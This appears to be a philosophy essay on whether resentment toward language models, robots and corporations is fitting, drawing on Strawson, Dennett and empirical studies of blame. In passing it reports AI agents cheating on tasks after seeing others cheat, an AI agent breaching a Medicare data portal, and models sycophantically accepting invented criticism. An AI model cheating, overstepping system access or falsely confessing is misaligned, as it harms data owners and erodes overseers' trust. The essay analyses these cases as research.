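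The tiger gave the hunter's life no weight either, so Talbert needs to explain how the psychopath differs. He can say that the tiger never considered whether the hunter's pain was a reason to stop, while the psychopath considered it and decided that it wasn't. This is a good answer if the psychopath understands what he is rejecting. Otherwise he is like a colour-blind man who insists that two ties match, who hasn't rejected the evidence of their colours because he can't see it.

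Experiments have not settled how much psychopaths understand about morality. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked offenders in British secure hospitals about acts most people think are wrong even without a rule against them, such as hitting someone, and acts they think are wrong only because of a rule, such as talking in class. The psychopaths didn't draw the distinction, and tended to call both kinds wrong even without a rule. They may have been trying to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners in advance how many acts on a list most people consider wrong even without a rule, so that calling everything wrong wouldn't help. Prisoners with high overall scores for psychopathy sorted the acts about as well as the others.

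Aharoni's result is evidence that psychopaths can tell what others regard as moral. It doesn't show that they see why morality matters, since an atheist can tell sins from crimes without believing in sin. If Watson is right that Harris understood the moral demand and rejected it, the hard question about any particular psychopath is whether he has done the same or has never felt it as a demand.

### Corporations

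Suppose a company keeps selling a gas heater after learning of a fault, and the heater poisons a family. The survivors may resent the company itself. In "Participant Reactive Attitudes and Collective Responsibility" (2003), Deborah Tollefsen argued that people direct such attitudes at groups, and that they are not always just resenting the members. She thought the practice makes sense because organisations can take part in moral exchanges, for example by answering criticism, or by apologising and changing what they do.

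A company's judgements can differ from those of the people who run it, which complicates the reply that the family should resent the directors, just as Joe's friend should resent Bloggs. Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied many cases like the following. Suppose three directors vote on whether the fault is rare and whether it does little harm, and company policy is to keep selling if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

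| | Is the fault rare? | Does it do little harm? | Should we keep selling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company keeps selling the heater, although two of its three directors, Beth and Carla, think it should stop. They may deserve some blame for going along with the policy, but it was the company, and not either of them, that judged the heater safe enough to sell.

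In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), List argued that a group can be responsible only if it can make moral judgements about its options and act on them, has access to the information these judgements require, and controls what it does. He thought a well-organised company can meet all three conditions. Dennett had noticed that Rawls allowed firms, churches and nations among the parties who agree on principles of justice, but Dennett himself set aside such "compound moral persons".

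Manuel Velasquez denied in 1983 that corporations are morally responsible for anything. He held that an agent is responsible only for what it brings about by carrying out its own intentions with its own body, and that in a company only the employees do this. The vote on the heater is a problem for his view because no individual's intention matches the decision. He could reply that the case shows only that several people were each partly to blame for the poisoning, as when three careless drivers together cause a crash.

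A company also seems to fail Macnamara's condition, because it can't feel guilt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017) that it can have a state that plays the same role. A company might treat the poisoning as its own fault, take this into account in later decisions, compensate the family at real cost to itself, and change the policy that led to the sale. List doubts that companies have any experiences of their own, and some philosophers writing about AI argue that resentment requires a target that can feel. If both are right, no such reform would be enough. But if the aim of resentment is an acknowledgement that changes how the wrongdoer acts, the family could get that from the company but not from Ahmed, Beth or Carla alone.

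## Do language models meet the conditions for resentment?

Ana's calendar program cancelled her client's appointment because her manager wanted the hour. It is fitting for her to resent the program only if it is more like the adult who treads on a hand out of spite than like the tiger or the two-year-old. The theories of resentment suggest checking whether the program meets five conditions: it understands moral reasons, responds to them, has some regard for others, lasts long enough for someone to raise the matter with it, and is conscious. A program could meet some of these conditions but not others.

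Most philosophers who write about this take a position on AI in general. Fenoglio sorts them into an accommodating camp, which holds that a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent, and a sceptical camp, which holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness or the ability to act for reasons. Experiments on particular models now allow more specific answers to some of the five questions.

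### Grasp of moral reasons

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that having a moral concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways, which at a minimum includes telling moral rules from conventions. For moral understanding, she borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do both for a similar case they haven't met before.

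Current language models do well on this list. If Ana asks her program why it was wrong to cancel on the client without warning, she will get the explanation that he had arranged his day around a promise. If she changes the story so that the client had already cancelled on her twice, she can get an explanation of why that matters.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared language models' judgements of responsibility with those of human participants. Both read about patients who drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly, and rated on a five-point scale how responsible each patient was. Their ratings agreed almost completely on responsibility for the behaviour itself. For the resulting disease, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, stayed close to the human ratings, while other models assigned less responsibility. Like people, the models gave lower ratings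 to patients who had given up the harmful habit, and the reduction was much larger for the disease than for the habit.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that such performances show no moral judgement. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and he says it can't reconcile the two or treat either as binding. But a barrister can also argue both sides of a question, and she understands both. If Ana pastes the two answers into one conversation, the program can say which argument is better and why. It usually can't carry its conclusion into the next conversation, but that is because of its limited memory, not a failure to understand promises.

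The strongest models therefore meet this condition if grasping a moral reason means being able to use it. Semler wrote in 2025 that no existing thing has moral understanding but lacks consciousness. That claim is now hard to defend by the tests she accepts, unless the models are conscious. Philosophers who think that understanding a wrong requires having felt something will say that the tests are too easy.

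### Responsiveness to moral reasons

A person can know what is right and ignore it. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. In Semler's example, a man called Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and injure nobody. Aleks has to notice that someone would get hurt, count this as a reason against the quick path, and be able to change his route because of it. The third ability implies that he would have decided differently if the reasons had been different.

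The healthcare study takes its title from a gap between judging and acting. Its models assessed patients' responsibility much as people did but refused to act on the assessment. The refusal may have been a response to a moral reason rather than a failure to respond to reasons. A doctor, for example, may believe that a smoker is responsible for his lung disease but that this should make no difference to his treatment. If the models refused for a similar reason, they gave it more weight than the human participants did. Either way, the gap shows that nobody can safely infer what a model will do from its statements about who is to blame.

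Vaid's experiments on cheating are better evidence about the third ability. An honest teammate's warning cut cheating by two-thirds even though it didn't make cheating less likely to succeed, so these agents seem to have responded to the content of the warning. Yet almost all agents of the same model broke the rule after seeing a teammate get away with breaking it.

People also break rules they understand, and we resent them for it because they could have done better. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* distinguishes such people from things that malfunction by whether they are committed to the norm they break. An agent that violates a norm it is committed to is, at first sight, blameworthy, while a system without that commitment is merely incompetent when it violates the norm and deserves no praise when it complies. Commitment takes more than a tendency to comply.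 Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, the paper says that one must at least be ready to criticise oneself or accept criticism from others.

Language models accept criticism so readily that they apologise for faults users have made up. Someone who accepts every criticism shows no more commitment to a particular norm than someone who accepts none. A better test would be whether an agent that had cheated accepted the charge of cheating, rejected a false charge of lying, and behaved differently on the next task. Until models reliably pass tests like that, it is fair to say that they meet the condition in part, and that some meet it much better than others.

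### Sampling and choosing

Keshet's main argument would overturn even this partial conclusion. He holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can take its actions as its own and answer for them, and that nothing in how a language model produces text amounts to doing so.

At each step, the model gives every possible next piece of text a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the computer then picks one piece at random according to those probabilities:

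$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose Ana's program is about to write either "move" or "keep" next to an appointment, and the scores are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "move" 73% of the time. At 0.5, it writes "move" 88% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

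Because of this random step, the same request can get different answers. Keshet warns against mistaking this variation for free choice. In his view, an action is free because it belongs to the agent, and random selection among likely words does not make those words belong to anyone.

He is right that randomness isn't choice. But developers can turn the randomness off, and a program that always writes "move" is no more or less an agent than one that writes it 73% of the time. Whether a model responds to reasons depends on how it computes the scores. If "keep" scores higher when the client has travelled a long way to see Ana, his journey has affected the scores before any sampling takes place.

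Keshet replies in advance that the scores reflect statistical patterns, and that even models which compare several lines of reasoning are selecting statistically, without recognising reasons as reasons. But a complete account of a model's statistics doesn't by itself show that it isn't weighing the client's journey, just as a complete account of the circuits in Dennett's desk calculator doesn't show that it isn't multiplying. Keshet also describes training as the prediction of existing text, with sampling used only afterwards. That is true of the first stage, but developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This doesn't mean that the model makes commitments, but the consequences of its outputs have shaped it, as well as the statistics of other people's sentences.

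Keshet's argument rests on a distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. If you see a dog in the yard and think "there's a dog", the thought means something to you, and if there is no dog, you are mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if it is wrong, it has malfunctioned. Keshet thinks language models, like the thermometer, have only derived intentionality. He considers the objection that we predict models successfully by ascribing beliefs to them, and answers that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs mean anything to the system.

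Anyone who shares Dennett's view of belief will reject the distinction, and no experiment on models seems able to settle the disagreement. The thermometer is also a rather poor comparison, because it can't detect that its reading is wrong. Ana's program can check the calendar, find that it had the wrong day, and correct the three other appointments that depended on it.

### Regard for others

The strongest argument that AI systems can show good or ill will, and not just affect people, comes from Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They describe two taxi drivers. Travis, who is human, cares only about profit. On a dark, narrow lane, while his passengers are deep in conversation, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with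 the same goal, makes the same calculation and does the same thing. They argue that if Travis shows a lack of good will, Tesber does too.

Their answer uses a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an act if a lack of desire for something right or good explains the act. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people, and it would have stopped if it had one.

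One could say much the same of a tiger, so they add that the missing desire explains the act only if the agent could easily have had it. Crops fail because the rain didn't come, but nobody would say they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth, even if that would have saved them. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, while biology keeps a dog or a toddler from acquiring such a sophisticated desire.

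The condition gives the right verdict about toddlers, but seemingly for the wrong reason. How easily Tesber could have been different depends on its designers, so the explanation concerns what they failed to do. If breeders found an easy way to make tigers gentle, an ordinary tiger that mauled someone the next day would show no more contempt for its victim than one that mauled someone before the discovery.

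It is also unclear whether a language model has desires on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which holds that to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. When a man's dance partner smiles at his step, a signal in his brain strengthens whatever produced the step, and on this theory his wanting her to smile consists in that process. A language model goes through something similar during reinforcement learning. But its developers normally fix its internal numbers before releasing it, so nothing that happens in Ana's calendar works as a reward at the time. Altehenger and colleagues also consider the more common view that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On that view, Ana's program can easily have desires.

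Raimo Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that any goals robots have were given to them by engineers, so robots resemble manipulated people. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if wicked neuroscientists had made him so. Watson took a similar view of Robert Harris's terrible childhood. The reply works if Tesber is ruthless in the first place.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't justify resentment. The blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend consists of a bad opinion of the agent and disapproval of what it did, and they say it involves no anger, resentment or indignation. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) is more sceptical, and recommends the objective attitude toward agent-like AI for all three of Shoemaker's kinds of responsibility. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King hold instead that a decision-making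 algorithm can show too little concern for a group of people, and that resentment and indignation can then be appropriate.

Language models are a harder case than Tesber because developers train them to be considerate. Ana's program might point out, without her asking, that the client has already bought a train ticket. That could show regard for the client or just a habit of sounding thoughtful. To find out, we would have to see whether the program still considers his interests when they get in the way of the task and nobody has told it to consider them. Vaid's most honest agents gave up a passing grade to report the faulty test, but he had told all his agents to report problems. It is undecided whether any model has regard for others, and a model that has none may be indifferent in the way the tiger is.

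### A self that persists to be addressed

A woman can resent her dead father, so resentment doesn't always need a target that still exists. But if resentment is a way of asking the wrongdoer to feel guilty and make amends, as Macnamara holds, then the wrongdoer must be able to recognise the deed as their own.

Suppose the program cancels Ana's appointment, and she complains the next morning in a new conversation. The program can read the record of the first conversation and apologise. But if she showed it the record of a different program's mistake and told it the mistake was its own, it would probably apologise in the same way. By contrast, a man who has forgotten what he did while drunk recognises his own grudges when he reads the messages he sent, and he wouldn't accept a stranger's messages as his.

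In Vaid's experiments, when a conversation made an agent more willing to cheat, the effect mostly stayed within that conversation. What an agent picks up, good or bad, may therefore be lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it. Developers can give programs a lasting memory, so some of what Ana tells hers on Monday may still influence it on Friday. The program could then act on a complaint, but that wouldn't show that it regarded Monday's mistake as its own.

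Keshet goes further, claiming that a language model has no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown what it produces. This is too strong for a single conversation, in which Ana's program can withdraw one suggestion, stand by another, and plan the rest of her week accordingly. Language models meet the condition to some extent within a conversation, but generally not from one conversation to the next.

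### Consciousness

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of consciousness. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, memory and the control of action. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Semler thinks a moral agent obviously needs access consciousness. She denies that it needs phenomenal consciousness, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether a machine is conscious.

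Semler asks us to imagine a zombie, a being that works exactly like a human but feels nothing. The zombie has harmed someone. It knows this was wrong, can explain why, can give its reasons for doing it, and offers the victim compensation. It lacks only an idea of what being harmed feels like, and she doesn't see why that should stop us from holding it responsible.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, but it must have felt some pain and some pleasure to understand what it does to others. Semler replies that we constantly understand the importance of experiences we can't share. Most people have never been refugees, and nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet people can see why both matter. Semler admits that her examples all involve beings who feel something, and she calls her claim speculative to that extent.

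In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) reconstructs and attacks an argument by Neil Levy that moral responsibility doesn't require feeling. Levy argues that zombies, which feel nothing, can do everything we can, including whatever moral responsibility takes, so feeling can't be necessary for it. Madva objects that the first premise, that zombies can do everything we can, assumes what Levy has to prove. On a view like Strawson's, being a responsible agent involves being able to feel resentment, gratitude and guilt, which a zombie can't do even if it shouts "I'll never forgive you". Madva also finds it absurd to blame something wholeheartedly while knowing that it can't feel anything in response. He thinks the two points belong together, because only those who can feel what it is like to be held to account should be able to hold others to account.

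This argument combines two claims. The first is that a being without feelings can't show ill will. This seems doubtful, since a man who treads on my hand in contempt may feel nothing, and I may resent him more for that. Madva could answer that the man is at least capable of feeling, but he would then have to explain why an unused capacity turns a cold act into an insult. The second claim is that a being without feelings can't answer for its ill will in the way a resentful person demands. This is more plausible, because guilt hurts, and an apology from someone who could never feel bad about anything lacks something that most victims want. Semler grants that her conclusion may not hold on theories that centre on emotion, including Strawson's. This is a large concession where resentment is concerned, because her zombie might be responsible for what it did and still be a poor target for that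 emotion.

Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, defends the opposite view, that a functionally sophisticated AI could be a proper object of reactive attitudes, and so of moral concern, without being conscious. The attitude he names is love, and even if he is right about love, extending the conclusion to resentment would take a further argument. Love doesn't require that its object has done anything or could answer for it, so parents can love a newborn baby, whom nobody could fittingly resent. Strawson also placed some kinds of love within the objective attitude.

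Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, starts from Strawson and reaches a conclusion closer to Madva's. In one example, Jane falls on some stairs and can't get up for a while. Charlie, a stranger, sees her and walks on. Ho doesn't think Charlie was obliged to help, since Jane would soon manage by herself. But he thinks the participant attitude gives people reasons to show each other concern, so Jane had reason to resent Charlie's indifference. He calls these reasons human-relative because they hold between human beings as such, and he thinks a robot doesn't have them, even if it behaves as well as the best human.

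Ho mainly argues that a person may sometimes interfere with someone for her own good when a robot may not. If Charlie helps Jane up after she has waved him away, his reason to show good will counts in his favour, and a robot would have no such reason. Ho's view also bears on resentment. He would call a robot morally faulty if it let a child drown, because it failed to do what there was reason to do. But if it rolled past Jane on the stairs, it would not be withholding any fellow feeling she could expect of it.

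However, Ho stipulates that his robots have no emotions, consciousness or sense of self, and he says his argument doesn't apply to robots that are persons. It therefore applies to language models only if they are like his robots. Altehenger and colleagues point out that researchers are far from agreeing on which physical or functional properties consciousness depends on, and until they agree, nobody can say whether a language model has those properties. Madva's intuition is likewise about a being he knows can't feel, but Ana doesn't know this about her program. So it is undecided whether language models are conscious, and philosophers also disagree about whether resentment requires consciousness.

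### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out until September. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

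Someone taking the physical stance toward the agent would trace electrical signals from the chips in a data centre to the computers that run the portal. They could in principle explain everything that happened this way, without referring to patients or a portal. The explanation would be useful only for questions such as why the agent would have stopped if the power had failed.

The design stance explains more. An engineer would ask how training had shaped the agent's likely response to obstacles, which tools it had, and what was supposed to keep it out of other people's systems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, so it can produce an agent that looks for a way around a barrier when it should stop. The engineer could then change the training or strengthen the barrier.

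From the intentional stance, the agent wanted something and believed that getting into the portal was a way to get it. This supports predictions that the other two stances don't easily supply. If the portal had been secure, the agent would probably have tried something else, and if it had already had what it needed, it would have left the portal alone. These predictions distinguish the breach from an ordinary leak, in which a faulty database exposes data without anything looking for them. They don't require the agent to have had any attitude toward the patients.

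Strawson's two attitudes bear on how we respond to the agent. Suppose a patient, Joan, learns that an AI agent has been inside a system that handles information like hers. If she takes the objective attitude, she sees the agent as a hazard and wants somebody to find out how it got in and keep it out. She may be frightened or extremely annoyed.

If Joan resents the agent, she presumes much more. She presumes that it understood that the data concerned people who could demand that it keep out, and that it disregarded their demand rather than missing the point or thinking it had permission. The first presumption is reasonable, since a current model can explain why medical records are private. But an agent busy with a task may never have considered the question, just as a person can know a rule and not think of it. It may also have taken being able to get in as permission, much as Vaid's agents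 seem to have done when a cheat was accepted. That would be closer to an excuse than to contempt. If Joan also wants the agent to be sorry, she presumes that whatever entered the portal still exists and could own up to it, but that particular run of the model may have ended months before she heard of it.

After an injury, people usually ask whether it was an accident or an insult, and their resentment grows or fades with the answer. Joan could get stuck on that question. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that AI agents can disrupt how people regulate attitudes like resentment, so that a victim suffers a second harm because she cannot make sense of what happened to her. It adds that this can happen whether or not a human is responsible.

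The Australian government responded by planning a crackdown on AI. It directed its complaint at OpenAI and the industry, since a law can bind a company but not an agent that stops existing when its task ends. Part of the complaint doesn't depend on what the agent was like. The government didn't know of the breach for about three months, and people could resent OpenAI for that silence even if the agent had been mindless.

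Whether Joan could also fittingly resent the agent depends on what resentment requires.

| What resentment requires of its target | Could Joan fittingly resent the agent? |
|---|---|
| It can understand the demand for regard (Watson) | Perhaps, if being able to explain and apply the demand is enough for understanding it |
| It judged that her objection was no reason to stop (Talbert) | Only if it considered people like her and dismissed them |
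| It can examine its own conduct and knows something of human life (Dennett on HAL) | Perhaps, since it comes far closer than Deep Blue did |
| It can feel guilt and make amends (Macnamara) | No, unless something other than a feeling counts as guilt and lasts beyond the task |
| It is capable of conscious experience | Only if it is conscious, which nobody knows |
| It has commitments that mean something to it and that it takes as its own | No, if language models are as Keshet describes them |

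On the last three views, people have no good grounds to resent the agent, even though they predict it best as an agent. The comparison of Dennett and Strawson led us to look for such a system. Altehenger and colleagues would allow Joan to disapprove of it, which is less than resentment. On Watson's and Talbert's views, whether she has grounds to resent it depends partly on what happened during the breach. If the agent had noted whose data these were and gone ahead because nobody was watching, like Tesber on the dark lane, Joan would have at least part of a case for resentment.

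## Do people who ascribe intentions to machines also blame them?

Whether Joan would resent the agent in the Medicare breach is a separate question from whether her resentment would be fitting. Dennett conceded that people who predict a system's behavior from its beliefs and desires may find it psychologically irresistible to make a moral commitment to it. If so, people who ascribe more intentions to a machine should also tend to blame it more.

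A correlation between ascribing intentions to machines and blaming them would be evidence that one psychologically tends to lead people to the other. It wouldn't show that the blame is fitting, because people might be wrong about both the intentions and the blame. If some people ascribe intentions to a machine without blaming it, then the two are separable in practice as well as in logic.

The experiments are hard to compare because they measure different things. In some, people explain what a machine did, which isn't the same as predicting what it will do next. In others, people rate how much blame or punishment the machine deserves, which they can do without feeling angry. Strawson's resentment is a feeling, so a blame rating is only indirect evidence of it.

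### Was the robot cheating?

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, introduced a questionnaire that many later studies have used. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about the humanoid robot iCub. In one story, iCub is playing cards with someone who looks away for a moment. The robot leans toward the other player's cards and then returns to its place. Participants moved a slider toward the description they found more plausible, either that iCub was trying to cheat by looking at the cards or that it had briefly lost its balance.

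On a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental), the average answer was 40.73. Averages for individual stories ranged from about 10 to about 78. Of the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 27 leaned toward mental descriptions overall and 62 toward mechanical ones. Their individual answers clustered near the ends of the scale, so they mostly seem to have picked one kind of explanation for each story.

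The questionnaire measures how people explain behaviour they have already seen. A participant who chose the cheating description ascribed to iCub an intention that people resent in a card player, but nobody asked her whether she blamed the robot for it or what she expected the robot to do next.

The average is also difficult to interpret without a figure for human beings. Marchesi and colleagues tried to produce one, but participants found it very odd to describe a person in mechanical terms, such as the calibration of motors. Other researchers have asked people to rate how intentional an action was, a question that can be asked about both humans and robots. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* reports that participants in two such surveys gave robots much the same ratings as humans who did the same things. The paper cautions that people who read a scenario or look at a picture are giving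 a considered judgement, which may differ from their direct reaction to a robot. This seriously limits what the surveys can show about resentment, since people often resent an injury before they have thought about it.

### The missing half of the intentional stance

Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that these questionnaires detect only half of Dennett's intentional stance. They measure whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on them.

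Suppose two people watch a robotic vacuum cleaner turn toward the kitchen after its battery light comes on. Both say that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first assumes that it will do whatever is sensible given that desire and belief. The second assumes only that it follows a rule of turning toward whichever room it believes the station is in. So far they make the same prediction. But if someone has left a bin in front of the station, the first person expects the robot to look for a way round it, while the second has no particular reason to. Datteri suggests that the second person is taking a "mentalistic design stance", which Dennett didn't discuss. He thinks ordinary people may well take this stance toward robots, but that only experiments can establish whether they do.

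He also doubts that the mechanical descriptions in the questionnaire avoid attributing mental states. In one of them, iCub tracked a girl's hand movements, and a robot that tracks a hand presumably has some internal representation of where the hand is. A participant who chooses this description may therefore still think the robot has some kind of mind.

Datteri illustrates what a better test might look like with a 1995 experiment on infants by György Gergely and colleagues. One group of twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach a certain point. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it took a straight one they had never seen. They seem to have expected the ball to reach its goal by the shortest available route, so this experiment did measure prediction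 and the assumption of rationality behind it.

Datteri's criticism is right about prediction, but it matters less for blame. If a neighbour tries to poison my dog with something that turns out to be harmless, he has acted rather stupidly, but I still resent him. To resent him, I need to think he acted because he wanted to kill the dog, but I don't need to think he acted sensibly. A questionnaire that detects only ascribed beliefs and desires may therefore detect most of what blame depends on, even though it can't show that anyone has fully taken Dennett's stance.

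### A robot that pollutes the water

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, the philosophers Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) measured ascribed mental states and blame together in answers from 513 people in the United States. Each participant read a story in which Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season followed and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

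Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he had known about the pollution and wanted it. On the whole, they ascribed about as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the employee and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean this only loosely, so they also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favor these wordings more for the robot than for the other two.

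Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame far more than what kind of agent Jarvis was. With the other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent for about 4%. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less.

One comparison suggests that people can ascribe the same knowledge to a robot and a human and still blame the robot less. When Jarvis knew about the pollution but nobody fell ill, participants ascribed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the employee, yet blamed the robot slightly less. Stuart and Kneer draw no conclusion from this difference. Because it comes from comparing the averages of separate groups, it doesn't show that any particular person judged the two differently.

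When people did fall ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee, but they also ascribed less knowledge to it, which might be the only reason they blamed it less. Strangely, if the robot had known about the pollution, participants blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that after a real disaster, people look for a human being who is really responsible. But they also suggest that participants blamed the robot less because they ascribed less knowledge to it. If the first explanation is right, participants may instead have played down what the robot knew because they wanted to blame somebody else. Ascribed knowledge and blame could then be correlated even if ascribing knowledge to the robot didn't make anyone blame it more.

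Another problem is that participants had read in the story whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Those who agreed that the robot knew may only have been repeating what they had just read.

A second experiment, in Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), partly avoids this. They told 347 Americans about a robot called Jarvis that used a fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% risk of pollution. They varied the robot's abilities. The simplest version had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The second had those concepts too, could hold a conversation, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions, having learned to associate distress with a low battery or an overheated motor.

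All three stories gave the robot the same awareness of the risk, but participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was endangering people's health, and they blamed it much less. The other two robots got similar ratings for both knowledge and blame. So the robots that were ascribed more knowledge were also blamed more, as one would expect if ascribing mental states leads people to blame. But Kneer and Stuart report only that the group averages rose together, not how closely the two ratings matched in individual participants.

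They conclude that people start to blame a robot once it can reason about human minds. The experiment can't establish this, because the second robot also had more concepts than the first and could talk. Adding emotions made no difference to blame. Madva finds it absurd to blame something wholeheartedly while knowing that it can't feel, and so would have to say that these participants were confused or that their blame wasn't wholehearted. But a robot that associates distress with a low battery isn't a good test of whether feelings matter.

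Participants thought it was about equally wrong for each of the three robots to use the fertiliser, but they blamed the simplest one less. Judging that a machine did something wrong is therefore different from blaming it, so researchers can't measure blame by asking only about wrongness.

### Wanting to punish a machine

People may also want to punish a machine while ascribing very little to it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 US residents about legal offences committed in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. These were the average ratings on a four-point scale starting at 0.

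| | AI program or robot | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible was it? | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much should it be punished? | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware was it of what it did? | 0.54 | 1.92 |

On average, participants wanted a fair amount of punishment for machines they considered barely aware of their actions. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the US population, gave similar results. Lima and colleagues say that people want to punish machines without recognising any mental state in them, but they asked participants only about awareness. Someone might think a program had been trying to hit a particular target and still doubt that it was aware of anything. Participants also differed widely, and a significant number wanted no punishment for the machines at all.

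On average, participants didn't think that punishing a machine would deter it or give it what it deserved, but they did think it could learn from its mistakes. Participants who expected the machine to learn were no more eager to punish it than the others (the correlation was −0.02), while those who thought that punishment would deter it or serve as retribution were somewhat more eager (0.34 and 0.28). These correlations count against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that people who want to punish a machine may really want it to learn.

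None of this refutes Dennett's claim that any moral stance presupposes the intentional stance, because a wish to punish needn't be a moral response. The optimists Strawson criticised wanted to punish offenders purely to regulate behaviour, and a town council may order a dangerous dog destroyed without resenting the dog.

Researchers conflate blame and punishment. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, looked for research on the public's desire to punish AI and found very little. They point out that Adam Waytz and colleagues, in a study of accidents with self-driving cars, measured blame partly by asking whether the engineer should be punished, whether the company should be punished financially, and whether the car should be destroyed. But people may want a faulty car destroyed without blaming it, just as they may want a rotten tree cut down. Lima and colleagues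 cite several papers as evidence that people blame AI and robots, including one titled *People may punish, but not blame robots*.

Ungless and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra that comes closer to measuring anger, because it recorded what people did. Participants shared a sum of money with a computer program. When the program gave them an unfair share, they were willing to give up some of their own money so that the program would get less. They later recognised that money meant nothing to the program. Ungless and colleagues see a conflict here between impulse and considered thought.

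After a serious injury, this kind of impulse could create the "satisfaction gap" that Ungless and colleagues worry about, in which the law punishes a developer but the victim still feels that the thing that hurt her got away with it. They quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims can't simply choose to be satisfied when something other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. Deleting the program might not satisfy them either, because people don't regard turning a machine off as harmful in itself. Ungless and colleagues collected no new data on the gap and leave its size as an open question.

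### Where the blame goes next

Courts don't allow a jury to find an AI system at fault, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what jurors do instead when they blame the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, and each judged two of four cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, an AI system that leaked an unpublished manuscript, and one that deleted a business's data.

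The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers had taught them a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it was careless, the harm wouldn't have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. The percentages therefore measure a reasoned verdict, which a juror could reach without feeling any anger.

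Of the 190 jurors who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors faulted the AI much more often for the deleted data (37% of verdicts) than for the weight-loss plan (10%). One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it hadn't checked with anyone first, as one might say of a careless employee. Another gave it 35% but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

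The jurors then learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the percentages again. Three had reached identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript but revised them differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

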